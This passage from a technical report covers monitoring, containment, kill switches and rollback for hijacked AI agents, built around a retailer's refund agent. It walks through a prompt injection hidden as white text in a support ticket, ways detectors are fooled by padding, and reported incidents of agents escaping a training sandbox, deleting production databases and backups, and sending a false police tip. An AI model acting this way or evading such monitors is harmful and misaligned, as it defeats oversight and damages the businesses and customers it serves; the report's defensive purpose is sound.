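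The formula uses only tool names, so a $10,000 refund, a refund on the wrong order, and each of the forty lamp refunds all score 1.0. Detecting the lamp refunds requires another feature, such as the number of refunds per card per hour.

### Rules, statistics, sequence models and language-model reviewers

A fixed rule can describe abnormal behavior directly, for example "more than five refunds to one card in an hour". It needs no past data, and an analyst can see immediately why it fired. But it only covers patterns that somebody thought of, and the limit of five is a guess.

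A statistical baseline sets the limit from the data. If the shop normally refunds $6,000 a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of $500, a thief who takes $3,000 a day stays under a $10,000 cap but raises the daily total to six standard deviations above normal. A theft of $400 a day is within ordinary variation, and only a narrower count, such as refunds per customer, might reveal it. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) compared limits that adjust to recent data with fixed ones in simulated workflows. The adjusting limits led to earlier detection of all four kinds of anomaly tested, including sudden cost increases and agents drifting from their specification.

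More elaborate models learn from whole sessions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents a session as a graph in which each tool call is a point. Lines connect successive calls, as well as calls where data from one response appears in another's parameters. The graph helped little, and a set of decision trees did better without it, using only numerical summaries of the text in the parameters and responses. That text provided most of the signal. Without it, a detector had only tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the parameters, and it did poorly on tasks it hadn't trained on. Attacks that changed only a parameter, such as a file path, were the hardest to detect, and the graph model caught 37% of them.

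Language-model reviewers read the record of a session and judge it by its meaning. They need no baseline, but they are slow. Advani's sequence model takes 32 milliseconds per check, which is 17 to 27 times faster than the language models in the same comparison. Language-model reviewers can also be badly miscalibrated. Del Rosario trained one mostly on examples of attacks and tested it on recordings of 15 malicious and 15 harmless workflows. It caught nine of the malicious ones but cleared none of the harmless ones. It labeled five of those "suspicious" and ten malicious, including a routine report that an agent generated and emailed.

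Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several kinds of detector under the same conditions, including AlignmentCheck, Meta's checker from the previous section, which they ran over finished sessions. Their test data were AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and recorded runs from AgentDojo. Zavrak used RAS-Eval, with 4,402 sessions, and ATBench, with 999.

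| Detector | Tested by | Data | Harmful sessions caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on call text | Zavrak | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Decision trees on call text | Zavrak | ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Graph model on call text | Zavrak | RAS-Eval | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Statistical model of tool counts and behavior | Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% |
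| Sequence model | Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
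| Fine-tuned reviewer | Del Rosario | 30 workflows | 60% | 66.7% |

All the detectors in the table except AlignmentCheck were trained on both attacks and harmless sessions. A retailer with no recorded attacks would have to train on someone else's, and results from Abbasi and colleagues suggest this works badly. When they trained five detectors on AgentDrift and ran them on AgentDojo, none ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones more often than chance.

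One of the five, which only weighed the words in each session, had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, apparently because it had learned how the dataset's generator wrote its examples. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training sessions and in under 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck did rank sessions well on both datasets, perhaps because it checks whether each action serves the user's request. However, Meta had tested AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so that result may be slightly inflated.

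An attacker can exploit shortcuts like these. On AgentDrift, several detectors relied heavily on the length of tool responses, which an attacker partly controls. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the statistical model's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence model's fell to zero. They didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

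### Ten harmful calls in a million

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones gives:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to review each alert, a day's roughly 10,000 alerts take 833 hours, the full-time work of more than a hundred people.

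Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be, and improving its detection rate hardly helps. In general, if π is the share of calls that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

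πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For half of the alerts in the example to be real, F would have to be about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless calls. Every detector in the table has a much higher F.

Published tests usually understate the problem of false alerts because attacks make up so much of their data. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, between 16% and 86% of the test samples were attacks or other anomalies. They calculated that at a company where 2% of sessions are hijacked, which is still a very high rate, their statistical model would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with about 12 false alerts for each true one. The number of false alerts also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The same model flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those that AgentDrift includes to make detection difficult. A shop whose legitimate work resembles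 theft, with many refunds and address changes, should expect the higher figure.

Grouping calls into sessions leaves fewer alerts to read, but a larger share of sessions than of calls contains an alert. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector set to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of sessions.

One remedy is to monitor only the calls that can do damage. If 20,000 of the million calls are refunds and all ten harmful calls are among them, the same detector gives about 200 false alerts instead of 10,000, and roughly one alert in 21 is real. Another is to pass the alerts to a second detector, such as a language model. If it also wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would cut 10,000 false alerts to 100. The reduction would probably be somewhat smaller, since both detectors are likely to flag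 an odd but legitimate session.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) advises setting the alert threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. With this approach, a team that can read only 50 alerts a day will have to accept a much higher miss rate.

### Normal behavior keeps changing

Network monitoring deals with machines whose behavior mostly repeats. An agent takes different routes to the same result, so its baseline has to be a range of behavior. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests measuring this range by running the agent many times on the same task, with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory held fixed. The variation across those runs is normal for that version of the agent.

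A new model or an edited prompt can move the whole range. Engineers often measure such a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the agent uses each tool now (p) with how often it did in the baseline (q):

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

D is zero if nothing has changed. Here are three illustrative weeks for the refund agent:

| Share of calls | Baseline | After a model update | During a theft |
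|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Look up order | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Refund | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Email customer | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

The updated model only checks each order more carefully, yet its divergence is two-thirds as large as that of the theft. With a threshold just below 0.038, a slightly larger update would also set off the alarm. Divergence measures how much behavior has changed, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

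*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging every approved change to a prompt or model setting, and tracking which model version the supplier is running, since suppliers can change it. An analyst can then check whether a shift in an agent's behavior coincides with an update. If all thirty of a company's agents shift on the afternoon of an update, the update is the likely cause, but a shift in only one agent deserves a closer look. An attacker could still avoid suspicion by waiting for an update before starting.

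*MCPShield* (2026), a defense for agents that use outside MCP servers, compares a server's recent behavior with its behavior in an earlier period and has a model rate the drift from 1 to 5. It tells the model that new domains or a different number of tools can be harmless, and lists specific signals to report, such as a new network connection, a read of a sensitive file or a request for an API key. These signals are more informative than a single divergence figure, because switching to a better model would not obviously cause new requests for API keys.

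Replacing an agent's model with a different one can make a detector useless. Sanna recorded 1,198 sessions, half with planted malicious behavior, from agents built on six models, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on their own model and 49.2% on the others, which is no better than guessing. Timing differed most between models, while the order of steps stayed fairly stable. Some of the timing differences may come from the suppliers' servers. A shared detector that also received the model's identity as input was 90.6% accurate. The test compared models from different families, so an update from one version to the next should reduce accuracy less, but Sanna still advises retraining immediately after a major update.

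New tools cause a similar problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their sequence model, as if every tool were new, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A version trained with some tool names randomly hidden stayed at about 5% to 7%. A retailer that plans to give its agent a store-credit tool next month should train its model this way, since it takes little extra work.

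AWS recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. These produce fewer false alarms, but an attacker can shift them. If a baseline updates weekly and allows a 2% rise in refunds each time, refunds can nearly triple in a year without an alert. The retailer can guard against this by also comparing each month with a fixed reference period.

### The first thirty days

A new agent has no history to compare its behavior with. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advise companies to collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, and to start with the highest-risk agents. The article points out that those agents are running while the data is collected.

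The most dangerous agents therefore have the weakest monitoring for a month. If the lamp fraud is already under way, it becomes part of the baseline, and the detector will treat forty refunds to one card as normal. A model update in the third week makes the first two weeks of data partly obsolete. Thirty days is also too short to capture seasonal changes. For example, a baseline from October doesn't include the Christmas presents that customers return in January.

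Other controls have to cover the gap. Fixed rules and default-deny work from the first day. *MI9* (2025), a proposed system for governing agents while they run, starts with a baseline from agents with similar goals, if there are any. Otherwise it starts with cautious thresholds and refines them as data accumulates. Cautious thresholds will raise many false alerts, but a new agent usually handles few cases, so a person may be able to review every alert. The retailer could also use the month for the trial stage that AWS suggests for payment agents, in which a person approves each refund. The logs would then show the agent's normal sequence of calls, and the person's decisions would help keep theft out of the baseline.

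The company can collect part of the baseline before launch by replaying old tickets through the agent in a test environment. Repeating this with each new model version shows how much the normal range has changed before customers use it. Old tickets don't include new attacks or products, so replaying them shortens the blind period but doesn't eliminate it.

### Comparing the agent's account with the record

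Comparing what an agent says with what it does requires no history of its past behavior. An agent usually states a plan at the start and reports what it did at the end. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behavior, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

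For the refund ticket, the agent might report: "Refunded order 58213 for $149 and emailed the customer." Software can turn that into a list of claimed actions and compare it with the payment service's own log. Three kinds of mismatch are possible:

- The log contains an action that the agent didn't report, such as a second refund on another order. This is the most worrying kind, because it may mean that someone else is steering the agent.
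- The agent reports an action that the log doesn't contain. The model may have made it up, or the payment may have failed without the agent noticing. The customer is still waiting for the money.
- Both contain the action, but the details differ, such as $149 in the report and $1,490 in the log.

The comparison works best when the agent has to report in fixed fields, such as order number and amount. With free text, a model has to extract the claims first and can get them wrong.

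The agencies also advise comparing the agent's current objective with an approved baseline specification before it starts work. For example, an agent approved to handle support tickets shouldn't begin a session with the objective of exporting the customer list.

A consistent account doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. If the agent believes a ticket's false claim that the store manager approved a larger refund, it may announce the larger refund, pay it and report it accurately. Comparing the agent's account with its actions detects concealment and confusion, but fixed rules have to catch a wrong amount that the agent reports openly.

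### Logs that the agent can't change

All of these methods rely on the log. If the agent can write to it, a hijacked agent can delete the entry for the second refund or add one that makes the refund look approved, and comparing the report with the log will then reveal no discrepancy. Even without an attack, an agent that has to free up disk space may delete old log files.

The agencies therefore recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. SANS and AWS advise sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage. The enforcement point should write the entries, because it handles every call anyway and the model has no control over it. The payment service's log provides an independent record of the most important events, and also shows any payment that bypassed the enforcement point.

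Software can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes completely if one character changes. Deleting or editing an entry invalidates every fingerprint after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the log must also send its newest fingerprint to a separate system at regular intervals.

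The log can still contain hostile text, so a language model that reviews it needs the same protection as an intent checker, such as leaving tool responses out of its input.

Zavrak's results support keeping the full text of calls, since detection was poor without it. But the log then contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and an attacker who can't get into the order database may find the log easier to reach, so the retailer has to restrict who can read the log as well as who can write to it. Agent logs are also large and repetitive, which the agencies say makes it harder to find meaningful signals. A complete log doesn't guarantee prompt detection either. A later section describes a case at Anthropic that took two months to come to light.

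## Stopping, isolating and undoing automatically

If an alarm goes off at two in the morning and an analyst reads it at nine, a hijacked refund agent can keep working for seven hours. Containment limits the harm it can do in that time.

Standing containment keeps the agent in a closed-off environment at all times, with few network connections and no access to systems it doesn't need. Reactive containment begins after an alarm, when software suspends the agent or takes away some of its tools. Standing containment works even if nobody notices an attack, but it can only exclude what the agent never needs. The refund agent needs the refund tool every day, so only reactive containment can take it away.

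### Sandboxes, network limits and separate environments

Companies usually build a sandbox from some combination of these barriers:

| Barrier | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Container | Which files, processes, memory and devices a program can use, while it shares the operating system of its host machine |
| Virtual machine | The same things, by giving the program a simulated computer with its own operating system |
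| Outbound allowlist | Which outside addresses a program can contact; all other connections fail |

A container starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine, but a virtual machine separates the agent from its host more thoroughly. This makes a virtual machine a sensible choice for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

The refund agent could run in a container that holds no payment keys or customer files. If all its tool calls pass through the policy engine's gateway, the allowlist needs only that gateway, the server that runs the model, and the log server. The agent would then be unable to post customer records to an unknown website. A request for the $10,000 refund would still use a permitted connection, so the policy engine has to stop it.

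Companies can isolate agents with tools they already own. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, the Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis recommends firewall rules and network segmentation, which divides a network into parts that can't freely reach each other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise putting high-risk agents in separate domains. In their support-agent scenario, this separation would have made it harder for the attacker to move on to billing and refunds.

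Test and live systems should also be kept separate. Vasudevan, an engineer at AWS, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit took "clean" to mean deleting the database, and erased live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development from production, so an agent working on a test copy has no live data to delete.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices are mainly for organizations that train and test such agents, but a retailer can use several of them. One is to use each environment only once. If the retailer deletes the container after every ticket, files left by a malicious ticket can't affect the next customer.

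### From the alarm to the stop

Suppose a hidden instruction tells the refund agent to collect customers' addresses. The retailer has planted a fake customer record in the order database as a trap, which security engineers call a canary. The agent eventually requests that record, which is a warning sign because no real task needs it.

1. The enforcement point reports the request to a containment program that runs outside the agent.
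2. The program decides to stop the agent, without waiting for a person to confirm. Help Net Security gives the reasoning behind this part of the SANS and AWS guidance: an agent that sees a warning won't stop to reconsider as a person would.
3. The program takes four measures at the same time:
   - It revokes the agent's credentials and suspends its sessions.
   - It blocks outgoing traffic.
   - It disables the agent's tools and freezes its state, including the prompt, memory and unfinished work.
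   - It restricts access to data and makes every system log in more detail.
4. The program checks the payment service's and the database's own logs for any activity after the stop.
5. A person receives the frozen state, a list of the agent's actions and the tickets it left unfinished.

Each measure covers a gap in the others. Revoking credentials doesn't stop the agent from sending out addresses it has already read. Blocking outgoing traffic doesn't prevent refunds if the payment service is inside the retailer's network, and disabling tools affects only the calls that go through the enforcement point. The connection to the log server needs to stay open when outgoing traffic is blocked, or the log will miss what happens next.

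Freezing a container's state preserves evidence that shutting it down would destroy. The October practices recommend keeping the environment, the logs and even the tool calls that controls blocked.

### How much an agent does before it stops

The number of actions that get through depends on the agent's speed and on three delays:

actions before containment = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

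Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alarm, decision time runs from the alarm to the order to stop, and propagation time runs from the order until every service enforces it. If these take 20, 30 and 10 seconds, a system making two calls a second can make 120 calls before it is fully stopped. If a person has to decide and takes ten minutes, it can make 1,260 calls.

If half of those 120 calls were refunds of $149, the loss would be $8,940. The policy engine's daily total would limit it to $1,937, however long the alarm takes.

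A token that can't be revoked adds a long propagation time. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves, without confirming with the token service that it is still valid. If the agent receives a 15-minute token just before the alarm, it can make 1,800 more calls even if detection and decision are instant. The retailer can shorten the token's life or have services check a shared list of revoked tokens every few seconds. For payments, it is probably worth checking with the token service every time.

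The list also helps with Macaroons and Biscuits, the tokens that holders can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. Each narrowed copy carries an identifier that links it to the original grant, so one entry on the list can cancel all the copies, provided that every service checks the list.

In September 2026, an OpenAI model got around the internet restrictions in its training sandbox. A monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff had to shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room for its research systems, a central service that the software running its models checks with before generating output. According to OpenAI, a model stops making progress within 35 seconds of someone ordering its job to stop. The delay occurs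 because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them for every request.

At two calls a second, an agent can make 70 calls in 35 seconds, compared with 18,000 in two and a half hours. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the 35 seconds cover only propagation, so detection and decision take additional time. Control Room stops the model but not necessarily the program around it, so a command the agent has already started may run to completion.

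Detection can take far longer than the other two delays. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest tracking "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it, and using the figure to decide when to replace manual review with automatic containment.

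The formula counts actions, but a single action can do serious damage. Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a software company, along with the backups on the same storage volume. Few alarms would have been fast enough to stop it, so protection against such a deletion has to come from permissions and approvals.

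### Circuit breakers and graded responses

A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent when a threshold is crossed, and the agent stays suspended until someone resets the breaker. The canary is a good trigger because a single request for the fake record is strong evidence of a problem. Most other signals are weaker, so a breaker usually trips only after several of them.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks violations over the last 20 actions. If more than 30% of those actions are violations, which takes at least seven, a language model reviews every later action. If the controls wrongly flag 5% of harmless actions, a breaker that trips on any flag would trip in 64% of harmless 20-action windows. One that waits for seven flags would trip in about one in 30,000, or more often if a single odd ticket causes several flags. However, an attack that needs only one or two calls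 would never trip the seven-flag breaker.

With graded responses, a company can act on weak evidence without shutting everything down. The retailer might set these levels:

| Response | Example trigger | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | One session with an anomaly score above 8 | Everything, but only one refund a minute |
| Read-only | Three refused calls in a row | Read tickets, look up orders and draft replies for staff |
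| Pause | Three sessions above 8 within an hour | Nothing until a supervisor has looked; its work is saved |
| Stop | A request for the fake customer | Nothing; the program takes all four measures |

Slowing an agent down reduces the first factor in the exposure formula. An agent limited to one call every ten seconds makes 6 calls a minute instead of 120, which gives a person more time to decide.

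Lin and colleagues use five levels of tool access. When their system confirms an attack, it first removes destructive tools, then network access, code execution and finally writing. After five safe actions in a row, it restores one level. That order suits sabotage better than data theft, where network access should be removed first. Automatic restoration also seems too lenient after a confirmed hijacking, since a hijacked model can easily make five harmless lookups.

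The response can also be narrow. If forty refunds are going to one card, the retailer can hold refunds to that card and leave the agent running for everyone else. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists six kinds of interruption: pause, modify, narrow, escalate, defer and roll back. They can be combined. For example, a pause can end with a modified call, or a deferred call that gets no answer in time can lead to a rollback.

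### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping the agent leaves everything it has already done in place. To undo its work, software needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state at a known point, which may include files, conversation history and memory. Rollback restores that copy. It works well for things the company fully controls and badly for everything else:

| Action | Way back | What remains |
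|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Restore the earlier version | Nothing, if nobody used the edit |
| Requested a refund that is still on hold | Cancel it | Nothing |
| Paid a refund | Ask for the money back | A loss, if the customer refuses |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| Disclosed customers' addresses | None | The recipient keeps them |

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as asking for a refund after a payment. In the *Five-Plane* design, the software keeps a list of every action with an outside effect since the last checkpoint, and a rollback performs the opposite of each one where an opposite exists.

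A staged commit avoids much of this problem by delaying the effect. The agent prepares a change, and other software makes it final after a check or a waiting period. If the payment service holds each refund for ten minutes and containment takes one minute, staff can cancel every refund the agent made before it stopped:

irreversible actions = action rate × (containment time − holding time), or zero if the holding time is longer

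The retailer could hold emails in an outbox in the same way. It can't take back an address after disclosing it. Many customers would accept a ten-minute wait for a refund but not for a live chat reply.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before the agent goes live and putting stricter controls on them. It also treats rollback as a procedure that engineers test in advance, since restoring an old prompt may not be enough if the tools, settings or memory format have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

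Backups are the last resort, and the PocketOS case shows that an agent may be able to delete them too. The SANS and AWS guidance calls for immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

Rolling back can also cause new errors. Say the agent pays a $149 refund and software then restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent has no record of the refund and pays it again. The policy engine's total for the order would block the second payment, but only if the rollback didn't reset that total. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this kind of repeated action and a related problem, in which restoring a checkpoint also restores a permission that should have lapsed. One remedy is for the software to check a separate record of irreversible actions before the agent resumes.

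*Safe to Resume?* (2026) found five ways a legitimate rollback can go wrong. Roughly, the checkpoint may omit part of the agent's state or combine parts that don't fit together, the outside world may have changed since the checkpoint, the agent may choose differently the second time, or there may be no record of an outside effect. Because the agent may choose differently, software can't rely on a record of the first attempt to describe the second.

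### How often recovery works

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public reports of people using recovery features in real work, across 38 coding agents and other agent platforms. Of the 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 have an unclear outcome. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. In one case, undoing an agent's bad edit also erased work that the user hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

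Logs worked better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to diagnose and repair the damage. None of the 38 systems offered compensating actions for an agent's effects on outside systems. Several research prototypes do, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using these in real operations.

These figures don't give a success rate, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from the people who ran the agent was GitHub issues, which users file mostly when something has gone wrong. Language models also classified the reports first, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Still, a company that counts on its agent's undo button should test it first.

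When restoring a checkpoint works, it can avoid many repeated steps. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) made an agent fail after one, three or seven successful steps. Starting over took two, four and eight extra attempts, while restoring the latest checkpoint took one each time. The test saved a checkpoint after every step and counted only actions, so the result excludes the time and storage that checkpoints require.

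*Always-On Agents* finds that researchers almost never measure rollback as a capability, and suggests borrowing measures from databases, such as how much state a recovery loses, how many resources it uses and how often it succeeds.

### False stops and half-finished work

In the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, a company whose agents make a million calls a day gets about 10,000 false alerts. A breaker that acted on each one would stop an agent about every nine seconds. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't said how many of Control Room's stops were false alarms.

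According to ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point warns that users may work around controls that interrupt them too readily. It recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, but says agents that pursue their tasks too zealously are a much more common problem. For these agents, it proposes blocking the dangerous step and offering a safe alternative. In Check Point's own tests, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did without security controls.

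A stop can also interrupt a task partway through. If the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before sending the email, the customer complains again, and an employee who doesn't know about the payment may make a second one. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number, so that the payment service pays it only once no matter how many requests arrive. If the evidence for a pause is weak, the retailer could let the agent finish its current ticket, with a person approving the remaining steps.

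Other services may depend on the agent, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. For the retailer, that could mean sending new tickets to staff while the agent is down. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in an incident response framework (Japan AISI) that organizations that can't determine an incident's scope may suspend far more than they need to.

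Attackers can exploit automatic stops as well. Someone who wants to disrupt the shop before Christmas could keep tripping the breaker with tickets that look like attacks, even if none of them succeed. The retailer can make this harder by quarantining the suspicious ticket instead of the whole agent, and by limiting how much any one account can add to the count. If each account contributes at most one violation to a threshold of seven, the attacker needs seven accounts. However, repeated attempts from one account then won't stop the agent, so the policy engine has to withstand them.

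The stopping mechanism can also fail. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, all requests to the models fail until it is working again, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This applied to frontier research first, with other work to follow. Failing closed is safer than letting agents run with no way to stop them, but an outage in one service can then halt everything. Failing closed is a much easier choice for a retailer if staff can still issue refunds by hand.

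### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Agents can start other agents without operators always seeing the new ones. If the refund agent has five sub-agents that each make two calls a second, a stop that reaches only the parent leaves all five running, and they make 600 calls in the next minute. NHI Mgmt Group, which focuses on the identities of software, warns that revoking one session may leave other paths open, and that a security team may have to revoke the parent's identity and every credential issued under it at the same time.

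To do that, the retailer needs a register that lists each agent, its parent and its credentials. The containment program should stop the parent from creating more sub-agents before it works through the list, or it could miss one that starts in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise regularly comparing such a register with the agents actually running. Short-lived tokens help if the register is incomplete. The sub-agent that checks delivery details holds a two-minute token, so it loses access within two minutes even if it isn't on the register, provided the token service refuses to renew the token.

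Rollback needs the same list. One user in Hapuarachchi's data found that reverting an agent's edits left its sub-agents' edits in place.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill in which an organization orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer access any system and have stopped acting. An agent's statement that it has stopped doesn't count as proof. The retailer would look for late calls in the payment service's log, and should probably also check for scheduled jobs and queued messages, which can restart work hours later.

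### Who may restart an agent

A suspended agent should not have permission to restart itself, because it could then undo the suspension. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a commercial product that blocks a stopped agent from relaunching and from accessing the company network. An authorized administrator triggers the stop, and the product records every action for later audit. Requiring a person to trigger the stop reduces false stops but adds decision time, while restarts are rarely too urgent to involve a person.

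The October practices set out what to check first, at least for highly capable agents. The operator rebuilds the agent from verified copies of its model, code and tool settings, then confirms that the monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanism and permission restrictions all work. It also verifies that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone then documents the decision and the risk that remains. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, training, evaluations and deployments should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

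OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company built new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

The retailer's executives don't need to review every pause. A support supervisor could resume an agent that was slowed or paused on weak evidence, after reading the tickets involved. After a full stop, the security team should decide whether to restart the agent, because a supervisor with customers waiting has a strong reason to say yes. The retailer also needs to settle in advance whether it or its software supplier has the final say, a question IT Brew raises about agents built into business software.

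Whoever decides to restart the agent, it should get new credentials and a fresh session. The ticket that caused the problem should stay in quarantine, or the agent may read it again within minutes.

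## How the layers work together and fail together

So far, this report has described how each layer handles the refund ticket more or less on its own. In a running system, all the layers act on the ticket within seconds.

### One poisoned ticket, two runs

Suppose a customer has placed twenty orders, each for one $149 coffee grinder. The visible part of the ticket is a true report that order 58213 arrived damaged. White text below it contains instructions for the agent to refund $10,000 on that order and then refund the other nineteen, which arrived intact.

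With every layer working, the run goes like this:

1. The agent starts in its sandbox with its own short-lived identity and acts for a support employee.
2. It reads the ticket, white text included, and looks up order 58213. The record shows $149.
3. The model asks for a refund of $10,000. The token allows at most $149, and the policy engine blocks the call before any model has to judge it.
4. The model asks for $149 on another order. The order belongs to this customer and nobody has refunded it, so the fixed rules allow the call. The intent checker blocks it because the complaint describes one damaged grinder, from a different order.
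5. The model tries a third order and gets the same answer. Three refusals in a row make the agent read-only, and the ticket goes to staff.
6. An employee refunds the damaged grinder by hand.

The customer gets the $149 that the retailer owed anyway.

In the other run, the white text also claims that all twenty parcels were crushed in one delivery. The intent checker takes this for part of the complaint and approves every refund that reaches it. The policy engine still blocks the $10,000, but the nineteen undeserved refunds now look ordinary. Here is what the customer can gain as the retailer adds controls:

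| Controls that still work | Largest undeserved payout |
|---|---|
| No refund above the order total | 19 × $149 = $2,831 |
| Also approval once the day's refunds would pass $2,000 | 12 × $149 = $1,788 |
| Also a slower agent after an anomaly alert, and a ten-minute hold on payments | About $447 |
| Also approval for every refund after the alert | $149 |

The $1,788 figure applies if the agent has made no other refunds that day. In that case, thirteen refunds go through, one of them deserved, and the fourteenth needs a supervisor.

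The alert comes earlier, at the third order lookup. The agent rarely goes from a refund to another order within one ticket, and doing so twice raises the session's anomaly score to 9.4, above the threshold of 8. Two refunds are in the queue by then. If the alert only slows the agent to one refund a minute, the fourteenth request reaches the supervisor after about twelve minutes. Even if the supervisor cancels everything at once, four payments will already have left the hold, three of them undeserved.

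If the alert also requires approval for every further refund in the session, the third refund waits. Only one undeserved refund has entered the queue, and the supervisor has ten minutes to cancel it.

None of these controls reads the ticket, so the story about the crushed parcels has no effect on them. They do rely on an attentive supervisor, so the approval screen should show that one customer is requesting refunds for several orders.

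### Which check goes first

A call runs only if every check allows it, so the order of the checks rarely changes whether it runs. The order does affect the cost, the delay and what investigators find in the log.

SafeHarness, Lin and colleagues' system from the previous section, checks permissions before it asks a model to judge a call. Ordinary software confirms that the agent holds a valid token for the tool, that the tool's risk level is within the current limit, that nobody has altered the tool's description, and that the call doesn't touch a forbidden file path. Lin and colleagues chose this order to avoid using a model to judge calls that permissions already rule out.

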